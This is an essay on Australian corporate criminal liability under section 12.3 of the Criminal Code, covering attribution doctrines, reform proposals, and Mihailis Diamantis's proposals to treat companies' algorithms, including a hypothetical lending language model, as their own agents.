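# Corporate culture as criminal fault: section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, corporate algorithms and AI developers

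## How the criminal law finds fault in a company

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to treat a company's culture as its guilty state of mind. The Code sets out the general principles of Australian federal criminal law. It defines "corporate culture" as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the relevant part of it. The idea is that prosecutors need not also find a director or employee with a guilty mind if that culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), the Australian Law Reform Commission's review for the federal government, reports that commentators admired the rule but prosecutors almost never used it.

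The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed, mostly for US law, that the acts and decisions of a company's algorithms should count as the company's own. Combined with the idea that a company's culture can be a form of criminal fault, his proposal might allow a court to convict an AI developer for a failed safety culture. A safety culture is the shared practices and attitudes that determine how an organisation treats the risk of serious harm.

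Both ideas address the old problem that serious crimes usually require a state of mind, which a company doesn't have in any ordinary sense.

### Physical elements and fault elements

Under the *Criminal Code Act 1995*, an offence consists of physical elements and fault elements. A physical element is conduct, a result of conduct, or a circumstance in which the conduct occurs. A fault element is the state of mind, or degree of carelessness, that goes with a physical element. Lawyers elsewhere speak of *actus reus* and *mens rea*, but the Code's scheme is more detailed because it pairs each physical element with its own fault element.

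Take an imaginary offence of telling investors something false and so causing them a loss. Making the statement is conduct, its falsity is a circumstance, and the loss is a result. The prosecution may have to prove something different about the speaker's mind for each. The Code has four standard fault elements, running from most to least blameworthy:

1. Intention. A person intends conduct if they mean to do it, and intends a circumstance if they believe that it exists or will exist. They intend a result if they mean to bring it about, or if they are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A speaker who would much rather the investors kept their money still intends the loss if aware that it will follow.
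2. Knowledge. The person is aware that the circumstance or result exists, or that it will exist in the ordinary course of events.
3. Recklessness. The person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it anyway, when the circumstances they know about make it unjustifiable to do so. Proof of intention or knowledge is also enough.
4. Negligence. The person's conduct falls so far short of reasonable care, and involves so high a risk, that it deserves criminal punishment. Ordinary carelessness of the kind that loses a civil suit is not enough.

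If an offence does not specify a fault element, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for circumstances and results. Parliament can also remove the fault requirement by imposing strict or absolute liability.

The first three fault elements depend on what somebody believed, meant or was aware of, and they cause most of the difficulty in finding fault in a company. Negligence does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12*, part of its guide to the Code for practitioners, explains that negligence requires no proof that either the company or its agent contemplated the risk.

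### Borrowing a person's mind

Attribution is the legal step that treats someone's act or state of mind as the company's own. Physical elements are fairly easy to attribute. If an employee, agent or officer does the act within the scope of their job or authority, section 12.2 of the Code makes it the company's act. Fault is harder to attribute, and before the Code the law had three main ways of doing so, all of which rely on the fault of a human being.

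The oldest method is vicarious liability, which courts took from the law of civil wrongs. It makes a company liable for an offence an employee commits in the course of their work. American lawyers call the rule respondeat superior. The US Supreme Court adopted it for corporate crime in 1909, in a case about a railroad's transport rates, reasoning that a company profits from what its agents do and can act only through them. The employee can be of any rank, but federal courts require that they acted within their authority and meant to benefit the company.

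Respondeat superior depends on the guilt of an individual employee. A company that trained and supervised its staff properly can still be convicted for what one of them did, without proof that the company itself did anything wrong. But if the misconduct resulted from how the organisation worked and no single employee had the required state of mind, the company is not liable under this doctrine.

English judges instead developed the identification principle, which treats certain people as the company itself. Their minds are its mind, so the company is liable for its own crime rather than someone else's. In 1957 Lord Denning compared a company to a body, with directors and managers as its brain and ordinary staff as its hands. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, the leading case, Lord Reid counted only those who represent the company's "directing mind and will" and control what it does.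 Doing brain work, or exercising some managerial discretion under a superior, was not enough. The High Court of Australia approved this approach in 1988.

The principle works where the owner runs the business. In a large company, the board may be far removed from the decision that caused the harm, while the people close to that decision are too junior to count as the company's directing mind. The Privy Council loosened the rule in 1995 in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*. It held that where requiring a directing mind would defeat a statute's purpose, a court may work out whose knowledge the statute was meant to treat as the company's. Australian courts have followed *Meridian*. This approach widens the range of people whose knowledge can be attributed to the company, but the court must still find a person who had that knowledge.

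Australia contributed the "TPA model", named after section 84 of the Trade Practices Act 1974, a competition and consumer statute. It attributes to the company both the conduct and the state of mind of a director, employee or agent who acted within their authority. This closely resembles respondeat superior, but Australian courts insist that it is different because the employee's conduct becomes the company's own. The distinction may make little practical difference to a convicted company. Some versions add a defence for a company that took reasonable precautions.

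Prosecutors like the model because they can rely on a junior employee's state of mind. The Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed 25 important federal statutes and found that 15 had adopted some version of it. But the model doesn't help prosecutors when no single person had the relevant state of mind.

### When nobody knows the whole story

An example from the Law Commission of England and Wales shows how badly that can work. One company officer knows that a debtor is going to default. A second officer knows that the company could not survive such a default, but not that one is coming. The chair knows neither fact and announces in good faith that the company is sound. The company might then be charged with making a statement it knew to be false.

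Under respondeat superior, the prosecution must show that an employee committed that offence. The chair made the statement but did not know it was false. The two officers each knew one fact, but neither fact was enough to show that the company was unsound, and neither officer made a statement. None of the three committed the offence, so the company is not guilty.

The identification principle leads to the same result more directly. The chair is a very clear example of a directing mind, and the chair was honest. Putting both officers on the board would not change the result, because common law courts have generally refused to combine several people's innocent states of mind into a guilty one.

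The TPA model is the broadest of the three, but it still attributes no fault to the company here. The chair's statement certainly counts as the company's. On the Australian Law Reform Commission's reading, the prosecution may even take the conduct from one person and the state of mind from another. But one individual must have had the whole of the required state of mind, and here nobody did. Reducing the charge to recklessness probably doesn't help, because someone would still have to be aware of a substantial risk that the statement was false.

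The obvious solution is aggregation, which combines what everyone in the company knew and attributes it all to the company. The criminal law scholar James Gobert argued for it with an example. A manufacturer's scientists know that its production process creates deadly toxins, but not that one plant discharges them into a stream. The production staff know about the discharge, but not that children drink from the stream. The branch manager knows that children drink from it, but not that the water could kill them. If a child dies, the company may escape a manslaughter conviction without aggregation.

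That result seems wrong, but there is a reason for the courts' reluctance. Knowledge in the Code means awareness, and it is odd to hold that a company was aware of something that nobody in it had thought. Justice James Edelman made a similar point about unconscionable conduct in a 2016 civil case, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic*. He said it was not easy to see how a company could behave unconscionably when none of the people through whom it acted did so.

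Simply adding together what employees knew has another flaw, which matters more for criminal blame. It treats a company where a message went astray the same as one that arranged its reporting lines so that bad news would never arrive, though the second seems much worse. To tell them apart, a court has to look at how the company was organised.

For negligence, section 12.4 of the Code does let a court add together the conduct of any number of employees, agents and officers to decide whether the company's conduct was negligent as a whole. Evidence of negligence may include a failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who need it, which is a fair description of the debtor case. But the section applies only where negligence is the fault element of the offence, so it would not support a charge that the company *knew* its statement was false.

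### Who ends up in court

Scattered knowledge is mostly a problem in large companies, and an owner's involvement is easier to see in a small one, so we would expect prosecutors to do better against small companies. The Australian Law Reform Commission found roughly that. Corporate prosecutions were rare, with federal prosecutors beginning 580 cases against companies and 28,361 against individuals in the ten years to June 2019. The companies they prosecuted were generally small. The commission attributes this partly to the difficulty of proving fault in a large company, where authority is spread across divisions and the people who make decisions are often not the people who carry them out.

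The explanation is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than the finding suggests. Much of the small-company total comes from minor cases, perhaps 17 to 45 a year, that the corporate regulator runs itself against businesses that failed to lodge an annual report. Proving a state of mind is unlikely to be the main obstacle in those cases. Of the 14 criminal cases against companies that the corporate and competition regulators publicised between January 2015 and March 2020, seven involved small companies and seven involved the largest. The attribution rules probably skew enforcement towards small firms, but the size of that effect can't be determined from these figures.

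Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, told the inquiry that the older rules also arguably encourage companies to disperse knowledge and responsibility. If only an informed individual can make a company guilty, the company benefits from keeping individuals uninformed. Bant's own theory of "systems intentionality" instead locates a company's state of mind in its systems and practices.

### The drafters' answer

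In the late 1980s, a committee under Sir Harry Gibbs, a former Chief Justice, began to review Australia's federal criminal law. In its 1990 interim report, the committee rejected the TPA model for general use as "too draconian". It preferred a compromise in which an employee's conduct and state of mind would count as the company's if the company had failed to take appropriate measures against the offence. Later that year, Australia's attorneys-general set up the Model Criminal Code Officers Committee to work on a uniform code. This second committee dropped the compromise without explaining why and produced a more ambitious model.

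The older rules rest on what philosophers call a nominalist view, in which "the company" is just a name for a group of people and any fault must belong to one of them. The new committee sided with the realists, who hold that an organisation can act and be at fault in ways its members are not.

Peter French, an American philosopher, located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure. The organisation chart and decision-making procedures turn many individuals' contributions into a decision of the company. Pamela Bucy, an American law professor, focused on the company's ethos, which is less formal. On her approach, a company is to blame when its ethos encourages its people to commit crimes. The evidence includes its goals and hierarchy, how seriously it takes compliance, and whether it protects employees who get caught. The words "policy" and "rule" in the Code's definition of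 culture fit French's account, while "attitude" and "practice" fit Bucy's.

In a 1991 article, Brent Fisse, an Australian criminal lawyer, proposed a design much closer to legislation. He would have kept vicarious liability for the physical elements of an offence. For the mental element, he would have replaced it with a test of whether the organisation itself was blameworthy, because it had a policy of non-compliance or had failed to take reasonable precautions. He also wanted to make companies liable for responding badly after the event. The Code closely follows his plan for the physical elements and adapts his plan for the mental element, but it has no separate rule for a bad response.

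The committee called the *Tesco* test it was replacing "unrealistically narrow" and treated corporate culture as the company's equivalent of personal intent. It also quoted Stewart Field and Nico Jorg, who had argued in 1991 that a company's standing orders and settled practices are evidence of aims and knowledge that cannot be reduced to those of any individual. A standing order has authority in a company because of the process that produced it, even if nobody remembers who wrote it.

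The result was Part 2.5 of the Code, which contains the corporate rules, including section 12.3. The *Criminal Code Act 1995* received royal assent on 15 March 1995, and the general principles came into force on 1 January 1997. At first they applied only to offences in the Code itself. From 15 December 2001 they applied to all other federal offences as well. However, Parliament could exclude Part 2.5 from a particular statute and often did, usually leaving some version of the TPA model in its place.

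## How section 12.3 turns culture into fault, and its record in court

A prosecutor relying on section 12.3 must first establish the company's conduct under section 12.2, which treats the acts of employees, agents and officers as the company's own. They need only have acted within their apparent authority, meaning the authority the company led outsiders to believe they had. Different people may supply different physical elements of an offence, but the Australian Law Reform Commission doubts that a court can combine several people's contributions into a single physical element.

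Section 12.3 deals with fault for offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Under subsection (1), the court must attribute that fault element to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Authorisation or permission is enough to establish fault, so the court does not have to work out what the company was thinking.

The Code does not define "authorised" or "permitted". Express authorisation is simple enough, as when a board issues instructions to break the law. Tacit authorisation is harder to pin down, and the concept appears nowhere else in the law. Subsection (2) lists four ways to prove authorisation or permission:

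- (a) The board of directors carried out the conduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- (b) A high managerial agent did so. This is an employee, agent or officer whose duties are such that their conduct may fairly be taken to represent company policy.
- (c) The company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law in question.
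- (d) The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with that law.

The list is not exhaustive, and a prosecutor can use different routes for different fault elements of the same offence. Routes (a) and (b) closely resemble the identification principle. If the offence requires intention or knowledge, subsection (5) prevents the prosecutor from relying on recklessness by the board or a high managerial agent.

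It is unclear how senior a person must be to count as a high managerial agent under route (b), or which of a company's many policies that person must represent. In a 2016 Queensland case, the judge accepted that a company's fund manager was a high managerial agent but did not elaborate.

A company can defeat route (b) by proving that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. The other routes have no such defence. The drafters never explained this difference, but they intended route (b) for one-off offences that the company had not been allowing. In such a case, a senior manager may have defied a company that was trying to prevent the offence. A board can't defy the company in that way, because the law treats the board as the company. In a culture case, evidence of real diligence still helps to rebut the prosecution's claim that the company tolerated the offence or failed to require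 compliance. But the company doesn't have to prove its diligence, because the prosecution has to prove the bad culture beyond reasonable doubt.

### What a prosecutor would have to show

The culture need not extend to the whole company, so one factory or trading desk can be enough. Section 12.3(4) adds two factors for the court to consider:

- whether a high managerial agent had authorised the same or a similar offence before
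- whether the person who committed the offence reasonably believed or expected that a high managerial agent would have authorised or permitted it.

The employee's belief matters because few companies have a written policy of breaking the law. If management says it supports compliance but does little about it, an employee may reasonably conclude that nobody will mind an offence. That conclusion is much less reasonable if the company has an effective compliance system.

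Comino (2021), in *'Corporate Culture' Is the 'New Black'*, argues that critics exaggerate when they say culture is too vague to prove. Management scholars usually define culture by shared values and assumptions, which are hard to observe. The Code's definition is closer to what organisational psychologists call "climate", meaning the practices people experience at work and the behaviour they see rewarded, and a prosecutor can find evidence of those. If a company's best salespeople break its rules without consequences, their colleagues learn to ignore the rules. If the company audits very few transactions and does nothing about the breaches it finds, it has arguably failed to require compliance. This is a good answer to the critics, although Comino accepts that the cost of investigating behaviour, rather than documents, may put prosecutors off.

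The drafters gave an example of how the rule should work. Workers know they will lose their jobs unless they break the law to meet production schedules, for instance by removing the safety guards from their machines. Suppose no director or senior manager has ever told them to do it.

A worker removes a guard during a shift, and section 12.2 treats the removal as the company's act. The prosecutor has no evidence against the board or a high managerial agent, so cannot use routes (a) or (b). Under route (c), the prosecutor can argue that the practice of dismissing people who miss their targets led workers to break the safety law. The workers' reasonable belief that senior managers would accept the missing guards supports this argument. If the jury agrees, the company is taken to have tacitly authorised the offence, and section 12.3(1) attributes the intention to the company.

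The drafters concluded that the company would be guilty of intentionally breaching safety legislation. The company would be guilty of reckless endangerment if its culture tacitly authorised workers to disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of serious injury.

This is a fairly easy case because the workers know what they are doing and mean to do it, so the culture only has to connect their fault to the company.

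### Whether a human being must be guilty first

The law is much less clear when no individual has the required fault. Section 12.3 refers to a company that authorised or permitted "the commission of the offence", and under the Code a person commits an offence only if both the physical and fault elements are present. On a strict reading, an individual must have committed the whole offence before the company can be guilty of it.

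The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, another part of its guide for practitioners, adopts this reading. In its main example, a construction company fails to ensure that its workers maintain safeguards, and a crane driver breaches the safety standards and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, which section 12.4 covers separately. The question under section 12.3 is whether it could also be guilty of murder.

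Under route (d), failing to maintain a culture of compliance can establish intention, knowledge or recklessness. The department argues that if this failure were enough on its own, nothing would distinguish murder by a company from manslaughter. It concludes that only the crane driver's state of mind can distinguish the two, so the company is not guilty of murder unless the driver had the fault required for murder.

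The example does show that something has to connect a bad culture to the particular crime, but this need not be a guilty employee. Routes (c) and (d) both concern compliance with "the relevant provision", so, as the department points out, a murder charge would require a culture that tolerated breaches of the law against murder or failed to require compliance with it. Slack safety practices on a building site don't amount to such a culture, so the murder charge would fail whatever the driver was thinking.

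The department has a better argument from the wording of section 12.3(4), which refers to the employee, agent or officer "who committed the offence". That seems to imply that such a person exists. The department's reading still makes section 12.3 broader than the *Tesco* rule, because the guilty person can be very junior.

Eric Colvin, a legal scholar, argued in 1995 that a court can find the fault element in a company's culture even if no individual has it. Jonathan Clough and Carmel Mulhern preferred this reading in their 2002 book *The Prosecution of Corporations*, and thought it would be "a backward step" to make a company's liability depend on an individual's. Section 12.3(1) does not expressly require an individual to have committed the offence, and Colvin's reading fits better with the drafters' view that an organisation can be at fault in ways its members are not.

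The choice of reading would matter in the debtor example, where two officers each knew part of the truth and an honest chair announced that the company was sound. Suppose the company had a practice of keeping bad news from the chair. On the department's reading, the company still did not knowingly make a false statement, because no individual did, but on Colvin's reading, a court might rely on the practice to find that the company knew.

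The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed to settle the matter by replacing "commission of the offence" with "relevant physical element". The prosecution would then have to prove that the company authorised or permitted the conduct, result or circumstance, but not that an individual was guilty.

That would make it more pressing to settle whether section 12.3 erases the difference between intention, knowledge and recklessness. Clough and Mulhern argued that it does, because once the prosecution proves authorisation or permission by any route, the court must attribute whichever of the three the offence requires. The Attorney-General's Department agrees that the section treats the three as a group, but distinguishes them by the employee's state of mind, so if the offence requires intention, an employee must have had that intention.

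The Australian Law Reform Commission believes the difference still exists, because the authorisation itself must amount to the fault element in the charge. It cites the safety-guards example, in which the drafters expected one culture to produce an intentional offence and another a reckless one. The drafters probably did want to keep the difference, but the section does not explain how a jury should tell an intentional culture from a reckless one, and subsection (5) addresses this only for boards and high managerial agents. Bant's theory of systems intentionality is partly an attempt to fill this gap.

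### One acquittal and many exclusions

Neither dispute has been properly tested in court. By 2020, the Australian Law Reform Commission knew of only one case that had considered the culture provisions, *R v Potter & Mures Fishing Pty Ltd*, which came before the Supreme Court of Tasmania in 2015. The charge was doing something with the intention of dishonestly influencing a Commonwealth public official. The prosecution used route (d), alleging that the company had failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

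Chief Justice Blow held that the company had no case to answer and directed the jury to acquit. He reasoned that section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness, but that the fault element of this offence was dishonesty.

The Attorney-General's Department had expected section 12.3 to cover dishonesty. At the time, the Code defined dishonest conduct as conduct that ordinary people would consider dishonest and that the defendant knew they would. The department treated the ordinary person's standard as a physical element and the defendant's knowledge as the fault element, and section 12.3 does cover knowledge. Whichever view is right, the jury never had to decide what the company's culture was.

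Blow also found it curious that the Code defines culture by its parts, so that "one rule amounts to corporate culture". Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, had similarly called the definition extraordinarily wide and vague in a 2003 article, and thought it missed the usual emphasis on an organisation's predominant attitudes. The breadth helps prosecutors, who might need to prove only one bad rule. But it is odd to say a company has a criminal culture because of a single rule that most of its staff may never have seen.

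Federal prosecutors told the Australian commission that they were relying on corporate culture in cases then under way. Five years later, Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025*, a guide for lawyers, still described the concept as "yet to be judicially tested". Guilty pleas can keep questions of corporate fault out of court. Jacobs Group, an Australian company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe foreign officials over infrastructure projects in Vietnam. The case reached the High Court in 2023, but Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court of Australia flags bigger penalties* explains that the appeal was about the sentence.

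Parliament has probably done more than anyone to keep section 12.3 out of court. In 2020, major laws on competition, financial services, tax, superannuation, consumer credit and the environment excluded it in whole or in part. When the government introduced the Code in 1995, the responsible minister described the corporate rules as a default for cases where Parliament had provided no other basis of liability. Six years later, Parliament excluded them from the federal fisheries statute so that the statute would keep working as before. A parliamentary researcher asked why members would choose older provisions that might make prosecution harder, a question that later parliaments do not seem to have raised.

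The exclusion for financial services is especially awkward because, as Comino notes, the royal commission into Australian banking, which reported in 2019, attributed almost all the misconduct it examined to poor culture. In 2015, Greg Medcraft, then head of the corporate regulator, had proposed extending the culture provisions to that sector. He wanted the law to reach "not just the fruit but also the tree". The proposal met strong opposition and Parliament did not enact it. In 2016, Medcraft said the regulator was not trying to regulate culture.

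Judges discuss culture more freely when deciding a penalty. In two cartel cases, decided in 2017 and 2019, the companies had pleaded guilty. Justice Wigney found that the illegal conduct was so well known in the relevant part of each company that it appeared to be part of the culture. Senior managers knew about it and took part, and the participants took steps to conceal it.

In civil penalty cases, courts regularly ask whether a company's culture is conducive to compliance, and they look at its training and discipline for evidence. Justice Lee warned in a 2020 case that a culture of compliance must be more than expensive systems and compliance staff "declaiming platitudes".

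So judges can evidently assess a company's culture, but this is easier when they are setting a penalty, because the court already knows that the company broke the law and culture is one consideration among several. At a trial under route (c), the jury would have to be sure that the culture existed, and then decide whether it amounted to authorisation and to the fault element in the charge. People consulted by the Australian Law Reform Commission worried about the number of steps, and a confused jury may prefer to acquit.

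### Two proposals for reform

Courts had barely applied the rule, so the Australian Law Reform Commission had almost no evidence on which to recommend major changes. It proposed that Parliament repeal the exclusions except where a statute needed its own method of attribution. It also proposed a small extension to section 12.2, partly to stop companies from outsourcing criminal acts. A company would become responsible for the conduct of anyone who acted at the direction, or with the consent, of an employee, agent or officer with authority.

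For fault, the commission offered the government a choice:

| | Option 1: amend section 12.3 | Option 2: replace it with a version of the TPA model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose state of mind can count | The board's, or that of any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority | That of any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority |
| Culture as proof of fault | Route (c) stays and route (d) goes | None |
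| Defence of reasonable precautions | Only where the prosecution relies on an individual officer, employee or agent | Available generally |
| If no individual had the full state of mind | The company can still be guilty | The company is not guilty |

Option 1 would also put most of the definition of culture into the plural, to avoid arguments about whether a single policy is enough.

Most submissions on the subject supported keeping culture as a way of proving fault. One advantage of Option 2 is that prosecutors and courts already know how the TPA model works, whereas the commission warned that settling the best approach under Option 1 could take years. But Option 2 would not address the debtor example.

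Option 1 might not produce many culture cases either. It would replace high managerial agents in route (b) with any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority. A prosecutor with evidence against one guilty employee would probably use that route and leave the company to prove that it took precautions. Culture would matter mostly when the prosecutor could not find such an employee.

A group of young lawyers in New South Wales argued for repealing route (d), objecting to basing guilt on a culture that does not exist. The commission agreed because it saw a conceptual difficulty in proving beyond reasonable doubt that a company failed to create a hypothetical culture that would have required compliance.

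This reason is not entirely convincing, because criminal courts often deal with things people failed to do, and the missing audits in Comino's example would be ordinary evidence. A better reason is that failing to build a good culture looks like negligence, but section 12.3 would treat it as intention. The law firm Allens, however, saw value in telling companies expressly that such a failure could lead to a conviction.

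In September 2025, Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) was still describing section 12.3 in its original terms, high managerial agents included.

### Why England and Wales did not copy it

The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the Australian model during its review of corporate crime. Its *Summary Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper*, first published in June 2022, made no recommendations but ruled out some options, including corporate culture. According to Mondaq's *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, the Law Commission found the idea attractive in theory but hesitated to recommend a model so heavily criticised in Australia. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* identifies two main complaints, that the concept was unclear and that it had not led to successful prosecutions.

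The Law Commission was also concerned about the burden on prosecutors, the gap over dishonesty and the lack of anything similar in English law. It read the Australian proposals of 2020 as a move away from culture.

That last point is doubtful, since Option 1 would keep route (c) and make it easier to use. Under Option 2, a company could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, which involves much of the same evidence about its policies and practices. The gap over dishonesty is a defect, but Parliament could close it by adding dishonesty to the section or redefining the term.

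Australia's federal prosecutors had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the lack of cases, telling the Australian commission that there was no sound basis for abandoning a largely untested provision. They have a point, because a rule can't produce many convictions if Parliament keeps excluding it from the statutes under which companies are likely to be charged. But section 12.3 has applied to offences in the Code itself since 1997, including bribery and fraud, and prosecutors have rarely tried to prove fault through culture there either. Parliament has since added a separate failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, which A&O Shearman's *Combatting foreign bribery* describes.

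## Proposals to treat a company's algorithms as its own mind and workforce

Under section 12.3, a prosecutor can prove fault through a company's culture, but under section 12.2 the prosecutor must still start with something that an employee, agent or officer did. Respondeat superior also starts with an employee, so both rules are harder to apply when software makes the harmful decision.

In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, Diamantis gives the example of a financial institution whose trading algorithm uses inside information. Suppose the institution also advises on takeovers, and the algorithm has learned that certain entries in the advisers' files predict a rise in the share price. Its engineers don't know that it uses those files, and the traders see only that it makes money. If a trader had read the files and bought the shares, both the trader and the institution would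 be guilty of insider trading. But the offence requires knowledge of the information, and here no employee has it. The algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind that the law recognises.

Existing law works well enough when people use software to commit a crime on purpose. In one US case, sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace agreed to fix their prices and programmed their algorithms to do it. One algorithm set its price just below the lowest price from a seller outside the agreement, and the other matched the first. Prosecutors could charge the sellers' executives because the executives had made the agreement themselves.

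Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) that often no individual is at fault when a company's algorithm causes harm. In machine learning, engineers set a goal and train a program on examples, and the program adjusts itself until it performs the task well. The result may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Large teams build these systems, so it may be impossible to trace the harm to one programmer. The harm may even come from an unexpected interaction between one company's software, another's way of using it and a third's hardware.

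This argument is stronger for fault than for conduct. Somebody normally decides to switch the software on, and if the offence consists of causing a result, a court could treat that decision as the conduct that caused it. But if the offence consists of an act such as buying shares, it is less natural to say that an engineer who switched on an algorithm in January bought shares in June.

Asked for a real case in *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Diamantis named the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. He said the prosecutor had reportedly declined to bring charges because no individual Uber employee had the state of mind that manslaughter requires. The example is imperfect because a safety driver was in the car, apparently looking down, and later pleaded guilty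 to endangerment.

Diamantis also warns that the gap rewards companies for automating too early. A company that is liable for its traders but not for its trading software has a reason to replace the traders before properly testing the software. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) claims that some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability, but Diamantis said in the interview that he was not aware of any corporate memo proposing this. The incentive probably exists, but saving on wages is a more obvious reason to automate.

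### When an algorithm's act is the company's act

Diamantis explains in *The Body Corporate* (2021) that a company has no body of its own, so the law has to specify which parts of it can act. Under respondeat superior, those parts are its employees. Diamantis would add any algorithm that the company substantially controls and substantially benefits from, which he later called an "employed algorithm".

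He takes both conditions from the reasons for respondeat superior. He requires control because liability is meant to prevent wrongdoing. The threat of liability encourages a company to use its ability to train, monitor and dismiss employees. A company can similarly choose the data used to train an algorithm, test the algorithm before release, and monitor and correct it afterwards. The powers to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down are evidence of control. No single power is decisive, and a company may hold one indirectly, through its legal or economic influence over another company.

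A test based on control alone would cover too much. A social media company has all these powers over its platform, but it would be unfair to treat every user's fraud as the company's act regardless of how responsibly the company supervised the platform.

Benefit is required out of fairness, because a company that profits from an activity should also bear the cost of the harm. The shareholders who ultimately pay the fine have usually shared in those profits. But a test of benefit alone would also hold too many parties responsible. Diamantis cites estimates that Google earns about $10 to $359 per user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500. Users get most of the benefit, but it would make no sense to blame a business that uses Google for Google's misuse of personal data.

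Requiring both conditions avoids these results, because the social media company does not normally profit from the fraud and the business does not control Google. Uber would meet both conditions for the car that killed Herzberg, since it designed and monitored its self-driving cars and could modify them or take them off the road.

Wanda Holbrook's case is less clear. In 2015, an assembly robot killed her at a car parts factory run by her employer, Ventra Ionia. The company benefited from the robot but does not seem to have designed it, and it is not known whether the company could modify or stop the robot. If another company had those powers, it would be a more suitable defendant. If nobody had them, Diamantis thinks Holbrook's husband could rely on ordinary respondeat superior, because a Ventra Ionia employee had authorised the use of a robot without essential safeguards.

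Diamantis argues that a company can make harm by a learning algorithm less likely, for example by auditing the algorithm regularly and adding software that checks its decisions against the law. Some may object that the company cannot control what the algorithm will do, but Diamantis replies that it can't guarantee its employees' behaviour either.

Others may worry that liability would deter companies from using valuable software. For that reason, Diamantis rejects strict liability, which would make a company pay for every injury its algorithms caused. His control and benefit tests attribute only the algorithm's act to the company, so the prosecution would still have to prove any state of mind that the offence requires. Whether this protects careful companies depends on how a court decides whether the company had that state of mind.

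He concedes that the tests are vague and would make litigation expensive. A fixed rule, such as a dollar threshold for benefit, would be more predictable, but companies could divide up their powers and profits to avoid it. The tests would also be little help with an algorithm that nobody controlled or benefited from.

Diamantis addresses his argument mainly to American judges, who developed respondeat superior and so could extend it to algorithms. In Australia, Parliament would almost certainly have to amend section 12.2 for the same result.

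### A model behind a paid interface

It is harder to say who employs an algorithm when one company builds a model and another runs it through a paid interface. Suppose a developer keeps a language model on its own servers. A lender pays for each query, sends the model loan applications with written instructions, and rejects the applicants who score badly. The model marks some applicants down because of their race.

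| | Developer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Trained the model | Wrote the instructions |
| Modify | Can retrain the model | Can change the instructions |
| Override | Can't change a loan decision | Can approve any applicant |
| Shut down | Can withdraw the model from everyone | Can stop using it for loans |
| Benefit | A fee for each query | The profit on the loans |

The lender resembles the business that uses a search engine, which Diamantis would not hold responsible, but it has much more control. It wrote the instructions, chose to rely on the scores, and could have overruled any score. It also keeps the profit on the loans, so it probably employs the algorithm.

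The developer has more power over the model, though the fees it earns from one lender may be too small to count as a substantial benefit. But Diamantis excuses the social media company only on the assumption that it does not profit from the illegal use, whereas a developer that charges by the query earns the same fee whether or not a rejection is lawful.

Diamantis accepts that several companies may control the same algorithm, so more than one could be responsible. His control test is about the power to prevent the injury, so the cause of the error matters. If the lender instructed the model to penalise certain postcodes, it could easily have changed those instructions. If the model marked down the same applicants for every lender, the developer was in the best position to fix it, although each lender could still have checked its own results.

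### Inferring a state of mind from behaviour

Even if the trades in the insider trading example are the institution's acts, the prosecution still has to prove knowledge. Diamantis would make a company liable for an employed algorithm just as if it were a human employee, but an algorithm, unlike an employee, has no state of mind to attribute to the company.

Diamantis had addressed this in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) with the extended mind thesis, the claim that outside tools can be part of a mind when they assist thought closely enough. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with mild dementia who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents can be among his beliefs. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what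 he reads in it. He also accepted the information as true when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers doubted whether this was necessary for it to count as a belief.

Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions of its automated systems. His basic test is whether the company uses the algorithm to fill an employee's role. If it does, a court should attribute to the company the state of mind it would attribute if employees had behaved the same way.

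In the trading example, if human traders had access to the advisers' files and repeatedly bought shares just before a takeover became public, the court would probably infer that they knew about the takeovers. On Diamantis's approach, it would attribute the same knowledge to an institution whose algorithm had the same access and made the same purchases.

The difficulty is that a company may be convicted without any real fault. The traders' behaviour is evidence of what they knew, but an algorithm's behaviour may not reflect any state of mind. One of Diamantis's own examples is an automated lender whose decisions disadvantage a racial group but may have a business justification. Human loan officers with the same record might be prejudiced or might be applying a credit rule in good faith, and a court could question them and read their emails to find out. But a court can't tell from the pattern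 of decisions alone which of these two states of mind to attribute to the automated lender.

Diamantis partly answers this by arguing that a company's mind is a legal fiction, so lawmakers have to decide what counts as corporate knowledge. That is true, but it doesn't show that the proposal is a good way to decide. Treating algorithms and employees equally is also a weak reason to adopt it if the rule for employees is bad, and Diamantis himself considers that rule, respondeat superior, a very poor measure of corporate fault.

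He therefore suggests combining the control and benefit tests with a better account of fault, such as Bucy's theory of corporate ethos, which closely resembles the idea of culture in section 12.3. An algorithm could then supply the company's act, and the company's culture could supply the fault.

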